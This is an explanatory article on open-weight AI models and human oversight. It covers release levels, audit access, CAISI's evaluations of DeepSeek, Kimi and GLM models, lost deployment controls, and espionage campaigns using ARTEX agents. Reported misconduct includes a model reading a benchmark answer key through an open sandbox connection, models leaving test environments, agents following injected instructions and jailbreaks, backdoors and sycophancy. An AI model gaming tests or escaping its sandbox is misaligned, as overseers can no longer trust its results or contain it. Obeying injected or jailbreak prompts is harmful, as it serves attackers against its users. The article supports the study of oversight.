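# Open-weight AI models and human oversight

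## What open-weight release is and what oversight needs

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds, so a person who has them can run, study and change the model without the developer's involvement. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and offer access as a service. This choice affects oversight, which is people's ability to inspect an AI system, monitor its use, correct or stop it, and hold someone responsible for it. Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine a model they could otherwise only send questions to. It also leaves the developer with no reliable way to monitor, fix or withdraw the copies other people hold.

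### What a person can do with the weights

A language model is a large calculation that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Programmers write the form of the calculation, called the architecture, as ordinary code, but training sets the numbers in it, called weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the data. The result is a set of files holding billions or trillions of weights. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its weights, so people who want to check a model have to test it or experiment on its internal calculations.

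Someone who downloads the files and the code that runs the model can use it as often as they like, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and pass copies on to others. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' survey of the research, gives examples of developers adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and fine-tuning lets people with far less money build on that work. The result is called a derivative model, and they can publish it too.

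Hardware limits who can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which no ordinary personal computer has. Many people therefore use these models through a company that hosts them, and that company, rather than the developer, sees what they ask.

The user of a closed model sends a request to the developer's servers through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and gets an output back. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, on their servers and under their rules. The user cannot look at the weights or keep a working copy, and has no say in whether the developer changes or withdraws the model. Governments can also cut off access. Stanford HAI describes a US Commerce Department export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

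### From closed service to fully open release

Developers can release a model in several ways between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example, at its first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer chooses to announce | Gopher (DeepMind) |
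| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions as the developer widens access | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Enter prompts and see outputs through an app or website | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run, study and change their own copy | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Do the same with the training data, code and documentation in hand | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

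A developer can also gate access by admitting only people it has approved. This works fairly well on a hosted service, because the developer can revoke an account. It works less well for downloads, since an approved researcher can send the files to someone else. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, though she gives an example of one failing quickly. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release. She finds that greater openness generally makes audits and outside research easier but makes risks harder to control.

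The levels describe what people can access, but not what the licence permits, and the term "open source" causes confusion here. In software it has a settled meaning: the licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the program, and the source code is included. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, published a counterpart for AI in October 2024. It keeps the four freedoms and requires the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A release of weights alone does not meet this definition, whatever its licence.

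Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia, OLMo and T5 among those that passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The organisation treats these results as a trial of the definition, not as certification.

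Critics find even this standard too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that it allows developers to keep training data secret, although that data is the neural network's equivalent of source code. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data, and that the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as medical records. It argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. The reply is sound for modification, since fine-tuning works without the original data. It is weaker for inspection, because even a careful description of a dataset does not let an outsider check whether a particular document was in it.

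*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), the Linux Foundation's scheme, separates two meanings of "open". It uses "completeness" for how much of the work a developer releases and "openness" for whether the licences are free of restrictions. It groups 17 components into three classes. The lowest, Open Model, includes the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including test results and a summary of the data. Open Tooling adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Open Science adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and weights saved at intermediate stages of training. Completeness is a matter of degree, but openness is pass or fail, because one restrictive licence on a component that a class requires keeps a release out of that class.

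BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand volunteer researchers built in public, is open by some standards but not others. Solaiman placed it at the fully open end of her gradient because people could obtain all of its parts. White and colleagues say it is not open at all because its licence forbids certain uses. The availability of the parts matters more than the licence to someone studying how the model came to behave as it does, but the licence may matter more to a company that wants to build a product on it.

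Most models that their developers call "open source" are much less open than BLOOM. The developer publishes the weights but not the training data or training code, and the licence often includes restrictions. Meta's Llama models, the standard example, came with conditions on use and with code for running the model but not for training it. Developers' reasons for withholding the rest include competition, intellectual property, the privacy of people in the data and fear of misuse. Critics use the term "openwashing" for presenting such releases as open source. The label matters for oversight because a buyer or an official may take it to mean that someone outside the company has been able to examine how the model was made. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, calls a model with published weights but undisclosed origins "open distribution" rather than an open model.

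Models can be closed, open-weight or fully open. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may keep other parts private. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) in 2025.

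At the end of 2026, the main open-weight families from China are Moonshot AI's Kimi, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.AI's GLM and Xiaomi's MiMo. Elsewhere, Mistral in France, OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Meta (Muse Glimmer) also publish open-weight models. Fully open models are rarer and come mostly from research institutions. The best known are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, and Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the most capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

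### Safeguards, and why release runs one way

Developers protect a model against misuse with built-in safeguards, which lie in the weights, and deployment controls, which the model's operator has to run. To build in safeguards, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to suppress knowledge it has already acquired. Deployment controls include input and output filters, user identity checks, activity logs, usage limits, and the ability to close an account or shut the system down.

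An open-weight model keeps its built-in safeguards when someone downloads it, but the developer cannot enforce deployment controls on that copy. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but each person who runs the model decides whether to use it. A hosting company can apply its own controls, but only to the copies on its servers. Release therefore makes built-in safeguards far more important, but it also lets other people fine-tune the model and perhaps train those safeguards away.

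Open-weight release is "one-directional", according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. The owner of a closed model can open it later, as OpenAI did with the largest version of GPT-2 after holding it back for nine months, but nobody can close an open model. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and no government can recall a released model.

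A developer that is unsure about a model's dangers has some reason to wait, because it can release the weights later but cannot take them back once released. This reason is not decisive, because permanence also protects good uses. A hospital or university that holds its own copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders the service offline. A developer that regrets one release can also keep its next model closed.

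### Four functions and several overseers

Each part of oversight needs something different. Inspecting a model means finding out what it can do, how it works and whether the developer's claims about it are true. Some of this requires only sending prompts, some requires the weights, and tracing a behaviour to its source may require the training data. Monitoring a model means knowing how people are using it and what it is doing, which requires some point that the use passes through, such as a server that keeps logs. Correcting or stopping a model requires control over the running copies. Holding someone responsible for a harm requires evidence connecting it to a person or company, and a law or other rule that makes them answer for it. Tse and colleagues concede that nobody has yet settled who answers when a third party modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

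Developers, the state, independent researchers and users have different powers and interests in overseeing a model, and open-weight release shifts power among them. With a closed model, the developer holds most of the means of oversight. Researchers see what it chooses to show them and users have to trust it, but a regulator at least knows which company to contact. Once the weights are public, according to Tse and colleagues, the capacity for oversight moves from the original developer to the people and companies downstream. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can log every query, test each new version before adopting it and switch the system off the same day. The developer can do none of this for the hospital's copy, and a regulator may not know that the copy exists, so both lose their overall view of how the model is used. Downstream users may not use the powers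 they gain, because many lack the skill, time and computers needed to inspect a model.

A single release can help one function of oversight and harm another. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights, and an independent researcher studying its internal calculations finds that a certain kind of request reliably gets past its training to refuse. She might never have found the flaw with prompts alone. She reports it, and the developer trains a corrected version. If the model were closed, the developer would replace it on its own servers, which would fix the flaw for every user at once. With open weights, the developer can only publish the new version, and cannot count how many copies of the old one remain. Careful users will install the new version, but companies that have built the old one into their products may not, derivative models will keep the flaw, and anyone who wants a model with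 that weakness has good reason to keep the old files.

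## What outsiders can inspect and test when they have the weights

The researcher who found the flaw had the model's weights, so she could study its internal calculations without anyone's permission. The weights also give her a version that doesn't change between tests, and she can keep studying it after the developer has moved on to other models. How much this adds to oversight depends on the test. Some of the best-known tests of open-weight models did not involve looking inside the model.

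### Why sending prompts is a limited test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders cannot audit an AI system properly if they can only query it through a service. The paper classifies the kinds of access an auditor might have by what each makes possible.

| Access | What the auditor has | Tests it adds | Does open-weight release provide it? |
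|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard sets of questions, hand-written attempts to make the model fail | Yes |
| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune | Automated searches for failures, study of how the model works, searches for hidden abilities | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Audits of the data and of the developer's decisions | Only if the developer publishes these too |

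Their main objection to black-box testing is that prompts can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so the result depends on their guesses about which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its decisions is little help, because language models' explanations often do not match the process that produced the decisions.

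Outsiders who see only a hosted model's replies also cannot tell which part of the system produced them. If the model declines a dangerous request, the refusal may come from its training or from a separate filter that the company runs. A download of the weights would include the trained refusal but not the filter.

Anyone with white-box access to a model can run it on their own machine and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change the output. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is much faster than guessing, though attackers can run the same searches. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models, including GPT-4, came from searches that researchers had run on open ones.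 Auditors can also fine-tune the model. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, and a little further training can show whether it can.

One example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With prompts, she can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but she may pick questions that don't reveal a difference. With the weights, she can record the model's activations and train a simple program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program cannot do this, the model probably does not keep the information it would need to pander. That is better evidence than a set of answers that show no pandering, though a more powerful program might find a signal that the simple one missed.

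Black-box tests can cover the whole product people use, including the filters, standing instructions and other software around the model, which a test of the bare weights leaves out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the results show how the system behaves in use. Someone who wants to know whether DeepSeek's own app is safe for schoolchildren has to test the app.

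### Research on DeepSeek R1 and the CAISI evaluations

When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, outsiders could examine a model close to the frontier without asking permission. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release with enabling independent safety research, citing work by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and by Zhou and colleagues. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, needs either the weights or equivalent access from the developer. Testers can measure how often R1 complies with harmful requests without the weights, by sending prompts to a hosted service, but they then have to allow for any filters the service applies.

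The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, has made measurements of this kind. Its parent body, NIST, published the first results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's refusal training). CAISI also tested agents, which are programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow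 malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A test through the service would have measured the combined effect of the weights and the company's filters. Results for the weights alone are more useful to a business planning to run R1 on its own servers.

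CAISI's test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 also relied on prompts, so anyone with an account on a hosted copy could have found the same result. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and counted how often its answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect.

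CAISI has used the same approach to check what developers claim about their models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro, its 2026 model, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it nearer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of test accounts for much of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%. Developers can tune a model to public problems or accidentally include them in its training data, so a test they have not seen is a fairer check.

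Running V4 Pro's weights itself helped CAISI keep its PortBench tasks private, because they stayed on servers it controlled. To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the tasks to the host's servers, where the company could record them and use them in later training.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions the result, pointing out that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a steady gap between Chinese and American models, while CAISI's shows a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, given that the Commerce Secretary used the 2025 results to announce that American AI "dominates". Because the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can rerun the public benchmarks on V4 Pro and compare scores. They cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI keeps secret, so the evaluator's claims are harder to check than the developer's.

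CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in more detail. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, which it noted might give different results, especially on safeguards. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, whereas Z.ai had claimed a coding ability between that of two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Researchers need the settings as well as the weights to repeat a test exactly, since GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommended for them.

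CAISI published no findings about a model's activations in any of these evaluations. It also did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed, so it says its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The evaluations are good evidence that weights let a government test a foreign company's model without the company's help, but they provide no evidence for the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues recommend, because CAISI did not report using them.

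A fixed copy also stays useful over time. In December 2025 CAISI was still using both versions of R1 for comparison, although DeepSeek had released newer models. Outside researchers can lose access to a closed model much sooner. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, learned from outside evaluations that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous one. That was the right decision for users, but it left outside researchers with no copy of the faulty version in which to look for the cause.

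### Two tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it between those dates and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, which the strongest models did on about half the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

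These numbers came from testing K3 before its weights were due out, so testers can give useful warnings about an open-weight model before anyone can download it. The institutes could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they gave its overall cyber score a wide margin of error because it rested on a single benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 24% here, but CAISI had reported 21% for it on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

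In August, news emerged that K3 had broken out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research firm, ran the test independently of UK AISI, the government institute whose free software it used. The firm set K3 a hacking exercise in which success means finding a hidden piece of text. K3 checked its network connection and found that it could reach GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the solution there.

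Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, traces the episode to the sandbox's list of permitted sites, which was meant for installing software but mistakenly included GitHub. K3 used a connection that the testers had left open, so "broke out" overstates what happened. The firm's researchers concluded that K3 lacks cyber controls, but the test supports only the narrower claim that K3 will use an answer key it can reach if nothing stops it. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left their test environments in the preceding weeks, and some reached real systems outside any test.

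Frontier Security could have run its experiment on a hosted copy of the model, because the testers only needed to exchange text with it and record the commands it ran. The weights are more useful for follow-up work. A second team can run the identical model with GitHub blocked, see whether it solves the exercise honestly, and compare its activations with and without GitHub access. That comparison might show whether the model represents copying an answer differently from working one out, which testers cannot learn from a log of commands.

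### What the weights leave out

Nobody can reconstruct a model's full training data from its weights. James Landay and his colleagues at Stanford HAI argue that this rules out whole areas of research, such as studying how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or auditing how fairly the data represents different groups. For example, outsiders can observe that Kimi K2 Thinking answers differently in Chinese and in English, but they cannot tell whether Moonshot AI intended this or the model learned it from Chinese-language websites.

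Auditors with access to training data have found problems that no study of weights could have revealed. Casper and colleagues cite two audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material, which earlier checks had missed. Most open-weight releases leave out their training data.

A current dispute shows the same gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a joint report that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to DeepSeek's account, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek concedes that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such material on purpose. Anyone can download V3 and notice that it sometimes sounds like an OpenAI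 model, but that could be true under either explanation. The training data and the records of how DeepSeek collected it would be far better evidence.

No one can yet read a model's intentions from its weights. Researchers can sometimes find where a model represents a particular idea, such as whether a statement is true, and they have explained in detail how some networks perform simple tasks. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that extending such explanations to large models is an unsolved problem. An inspector therefore cannot certify that a model has no harmful goals.

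The same difficulty applies to backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test. The House committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect. Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors. Searching a model's activations looks more promising, but this is still a research topic, and failing to find a backdoor is weak evidence that there isn't one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass between many parties, any of which could introduce a backdoor. Closed models can have backdoors too, and fewer outsiders can look for them.

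Cost also keeps most outsiders from inspecting the largest models in full. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, which few university groups could afford for long.

### Deep access without publication

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access to models, but they do not conclude that developers should publish their weights. They describe ways to grant that access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A company could build an interface through which auditors run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the model. It could let auditors develop their tests on a mock version and then run the finished tests on the real one. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites, with contracts and professional rules to deter leaks.

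Such arrangements can give auditors more than a download does. An evaluator inside the company could see the training data, internal test results and reasons for design decisions, and could question the engineers. Some evaluators already have special access. UK AISI says it tests models with the provider's cyber filters switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, and calls this common practice. CAISI measured the abilities of closed American models using versions that the public cannot use. For the most thorough examination of one model by a competent team, a well-designed audit inside the company is better than publishing the weights.

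If a company has not released a model's weights, outsiders need its agreement to inspect them. The company can decide who comes in, which tests they run and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement if the findings are embarrassing. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2024, the voluntary outside audits they knew of had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. They also note that Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They think developers will not necessarily offer the access that a rigorous audit needs.

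A law could replace the company's consent, as it does in financial auditing, where American auditors have to register with an oversight board and follow its standards. Such laws work best on companies within the country's reach. CAISI would have had little hope of placing inspectors inside DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, yet it tested their models and published results that neither company would have wanted to advertise. It could test DeepSeek's models because the company had already given everyone its consent and could not withdraw it. But developers choose which models to publish, and most of the strongest ones remain closed. To inspect those, outsiders still need the company's permission or a law that compels access.

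## What a developer can no longer monitor, correct or stop

Once DeepSeek had published its weights, it could not stop CAISI from testing them or criminals from using them, because the model runs on computers that DeepSeek does not control. Apart from a model's own training, the protections that closed developers rely on work only on computers those developers control.

### Controls before and after release

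The operator of a closed service handles every request before it reaches the model and every answer before it reaches the user. Most deployment controls depend on this access, which a developer gives up for every copy that someone else runs.

| Control | On the developer's own service | On copies that other people run |
|---|---|---|
| User checks | The developer can ask customers who they are and turn some away | The developer can screen people only when they download; a hosting company can check its own customers |
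| Input and output filters | They run on every request, out of the user's reach | They work only if the person running the model keeps them on |
| Usage monitoring | Logs reveal patterns of abuse across accounts | The developer sees download counts; only the operator of the copy sees requests |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off an abusive user | The developer has no account to close; a host can close one on its own servers |
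| Updates | A new version replaces the old one for everybody | A new version reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can remove its download page, but existing copies keep working |
| Content labels | The service can mark everything the model produces | The operator can leave the marks out or remove them |

Most of these controls pass to whoever runs the copy, so their value depends on who that is. A school that runs an open-weight model for its pupils can keep the developer's filter on, give each pupil an account and read the logs. These controls will be about as hard for the pupils to get around as those of a closed service. A criminal who runs the model on his own servers is both operator and user, and he has no reason to filter his requests.

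Hosting companies fall between these two cases. A host can ban a customer, but the customer can take the same model to another host or rent hardware to run it. Each host also sees only its own share of the traffic, so no one has the overall view that a closed model's developer has. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Their conclusion is a reason to worry less about lone amateurs, but not about foreign intelligence services.

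Losing the logs also makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. If a closed developer notices that many people are asking its model about drug doses, it can test the model on that subject and improve it. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on surveys, bug reports and download counts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to weigh a release's downsides against its benefits. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed developers, too, have only a narrow view of what happens downstream, since a company that sells access to its model may see a customer's requests without knowing what the customer does with the answers.

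Updates matter more when many products share a model. Tse and colleagues warn that if many applications are built on a few open-weight models, one unresolved flaw can make many of those applications fail in the same way. The developer of a closed model could fix them all with one central update, though the update may also change how a product behaves after users have tested it.

Content labels are marks, such as watermarks or metadata, that identify text, images or sound as AI output. A closed service can add them to each result it sends out. Someone running a model at home can skip that step, and Tse and colleagues say that people can also remove labelling built into the weights. They expect this to make fake images and phishing messages harder to recognise and trace. Labels would still help to identify the output of closed services, but viewers can infer very little from a missing label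 as long as good unlabelled generators are available.

### Recalling a faulty model

OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how useful central control can be. Users did not have to install anything or even know about the fault, because the faulty weights had never left OpenAI's servers. Central control had not prevented the fault, however. OpenAI released the update to the public before outsiders identified the problem.

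Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could put corrected files on its official page, and at that download rate many people would soon have them. But the faulty copies would remain in use, and OpenAI could not tell from the download figures how many there were, because one user may download the files repeatedly while another downloads them once and copies them to a thousand computers.

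The hacking tool ARTEX shows that people can still use freely copied software after its developer withdraws it. ARTEX lets language models carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, took the code offline on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. Nine days after the withdrawal, a group of hackers started using ARTEX in one of the largest campaigns yet reported. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

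ARTEX is ordinary software, and its files are much easier to store and share than the weights of a large model, so withdrawing a model that needs a rack of specialised chips might work somewhat better. Withdrawing ARTEX may also have deterred some people nobody counted. But it did not stop the determined users, the ones a developer would most want to stop.

Tse and colleagues recommend more caution before releasing a model's weights, since the developer cannot add controls afterwards. They argue that the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open-weight model, because no later safeguard reliably catches it. A test result that would be acceptable for a closed model with good monitoring might therefore be a reason not to release an open-weight one. They acknowledge that this argument holds only if the closed developer's controls work.

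### Two espionage campaigns

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its own service, which it attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002. It made the case public in November. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic's controls did not prevent the attacks from starting, but the hackers' requests went through its servers, so the company could see what they asked for and which accounts they used. It could then close the accounts, warn the targets and look for similar behaviour by other customers.

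A year later, the American security company CrowdStrike described a larger operation in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group linked to China. Over 11 days from 17 October 2026, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, while the AI agents decided which commands to run. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, with some work going to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

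The number of victims is less certain than the number of targets. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told reporters that the attackers had compromised about 140, but that figure includes intrusions for which the company has only moderate confidence.

According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike discovered the campaign when its threat hunters, who look for signs of intruders, saw attacks coming from a single ARTEX controller, the server from which the group directed its agents. The server intermittently exposed the group's tools, its files on the targets and transcripts of the agents' work, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. CrowdStrike got this kind of record, which a closed developer collects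 routinely, because the attackers were careless. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has also depended on what hackers leave behind. It obtained scripts and logs showing that Chinese state-affiliated groups used DeepSeek, but told The Business Times, in *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*, that it could not always tell which model a group had used.

Anthropic caught its attackers and DeepSeek missed its own. Whether this is because Anthropic's model was closed and DeepSeek's was open depends on where the DeepSeek model was running, which the details known so far do not establish. CrowdStrike refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM" (large language model), which may suggest that the attackers were paying for a service. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX contains no model of its own. ARTEX's documentation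 suggests that it can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. People who run open-weight models on their own machines often use the same interface, so this does not establish where the model was running either.

If the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek had the same opportunity as Anthropic to notice them and close their accounts. The case would then be evidence of poor monitoring by a developer and would have little to do with the publication of the weights. If they used another company's service, that company could have noticed and stopped them. If they ran the model on their own machines, no outside operator could have seen their requests. DeepSeek's account records, or the network addresses the controller sent its requests to, could show which happened.

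In an alert of 13 November quoted by The Vanguard USA, the FBI attributes the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models among ARTEX users to their abilities, their low cost and their lack of visible guardrails when users present an attack as a penetration test. The lack of guardrails is largely DeepSeek's choice. It could train its models to refuse more of these requests and still publish the weights, although attackers might then try to remove the refusals. A closed model with equally weak safeguards and no monitoring could attract the same users.

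The evidence that losing these controls matters is clearer for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have altered these models specifically for harmful uses and shared the altered versions. The original developers cannot close these users' accounts or block the images, because the models do not run on the developers' servers.

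### Failures of central control

Developers of closed models also lose control of them. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped from test environments, which made officials in Washington increasingly anxious, according to The Business Times. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both developers had the weights and logs and could switch the models off, but the models still reached off-limits systems.

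The incidents show that a developer can keep its weights private and still be careless or have insecure test environments. But if it discovers its own agents attacking another company, it can shut them down, study the logs and hold back the model until it understands what went wrong. If a customer's private copy of an open-weight model did the same thing, the customer could take these steps, but the developer could not, and it might never hear about the attack.

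Misuse of a closed service can also escape notice. The Business Times reports that a small Chinese company that sells hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. It wanted help decrypting a database of private messages taken from an employee's computer. Researchers learned of this from thousands of screenshots they found on a publicly accessible shared drive. OpenAI did not answer the reporters' questions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had noticed. If it had not, its logs helped the think tank no more than if the attackers had run a model on their own computers.

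Stolen credentials weaken identity checks and account bans because the attacker is using an honest customer's account. Amazon's security researchers found a campaign in which ARTEX agents searched for the keys that customers use to access AI services. The attackers used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys, The Vanguard USA reports. A service can cancel a stolen key once someone notices the theft, but an attacker with his own copy of a model does not need a key.

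There is some evidence that controls on closed models make hackers' work harder. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says Chinese hackers want Western models but need much more effort to get past their guardrails. His firm had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, which is more capable than DeepSeek's models, and believed it cost hackers too much to run. Li's account comes from one firm's observations of one group of attackers, and it does not separate the effect of trained refusals from that of monitoring. It fits the view that a determined attacker can get around central controls but often prefers a model without them.

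### The dispute over loss of control

In the misuse cases above, people used the AI for their own ends. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can reliably stop it. People disagree about whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely or harder to recover from.

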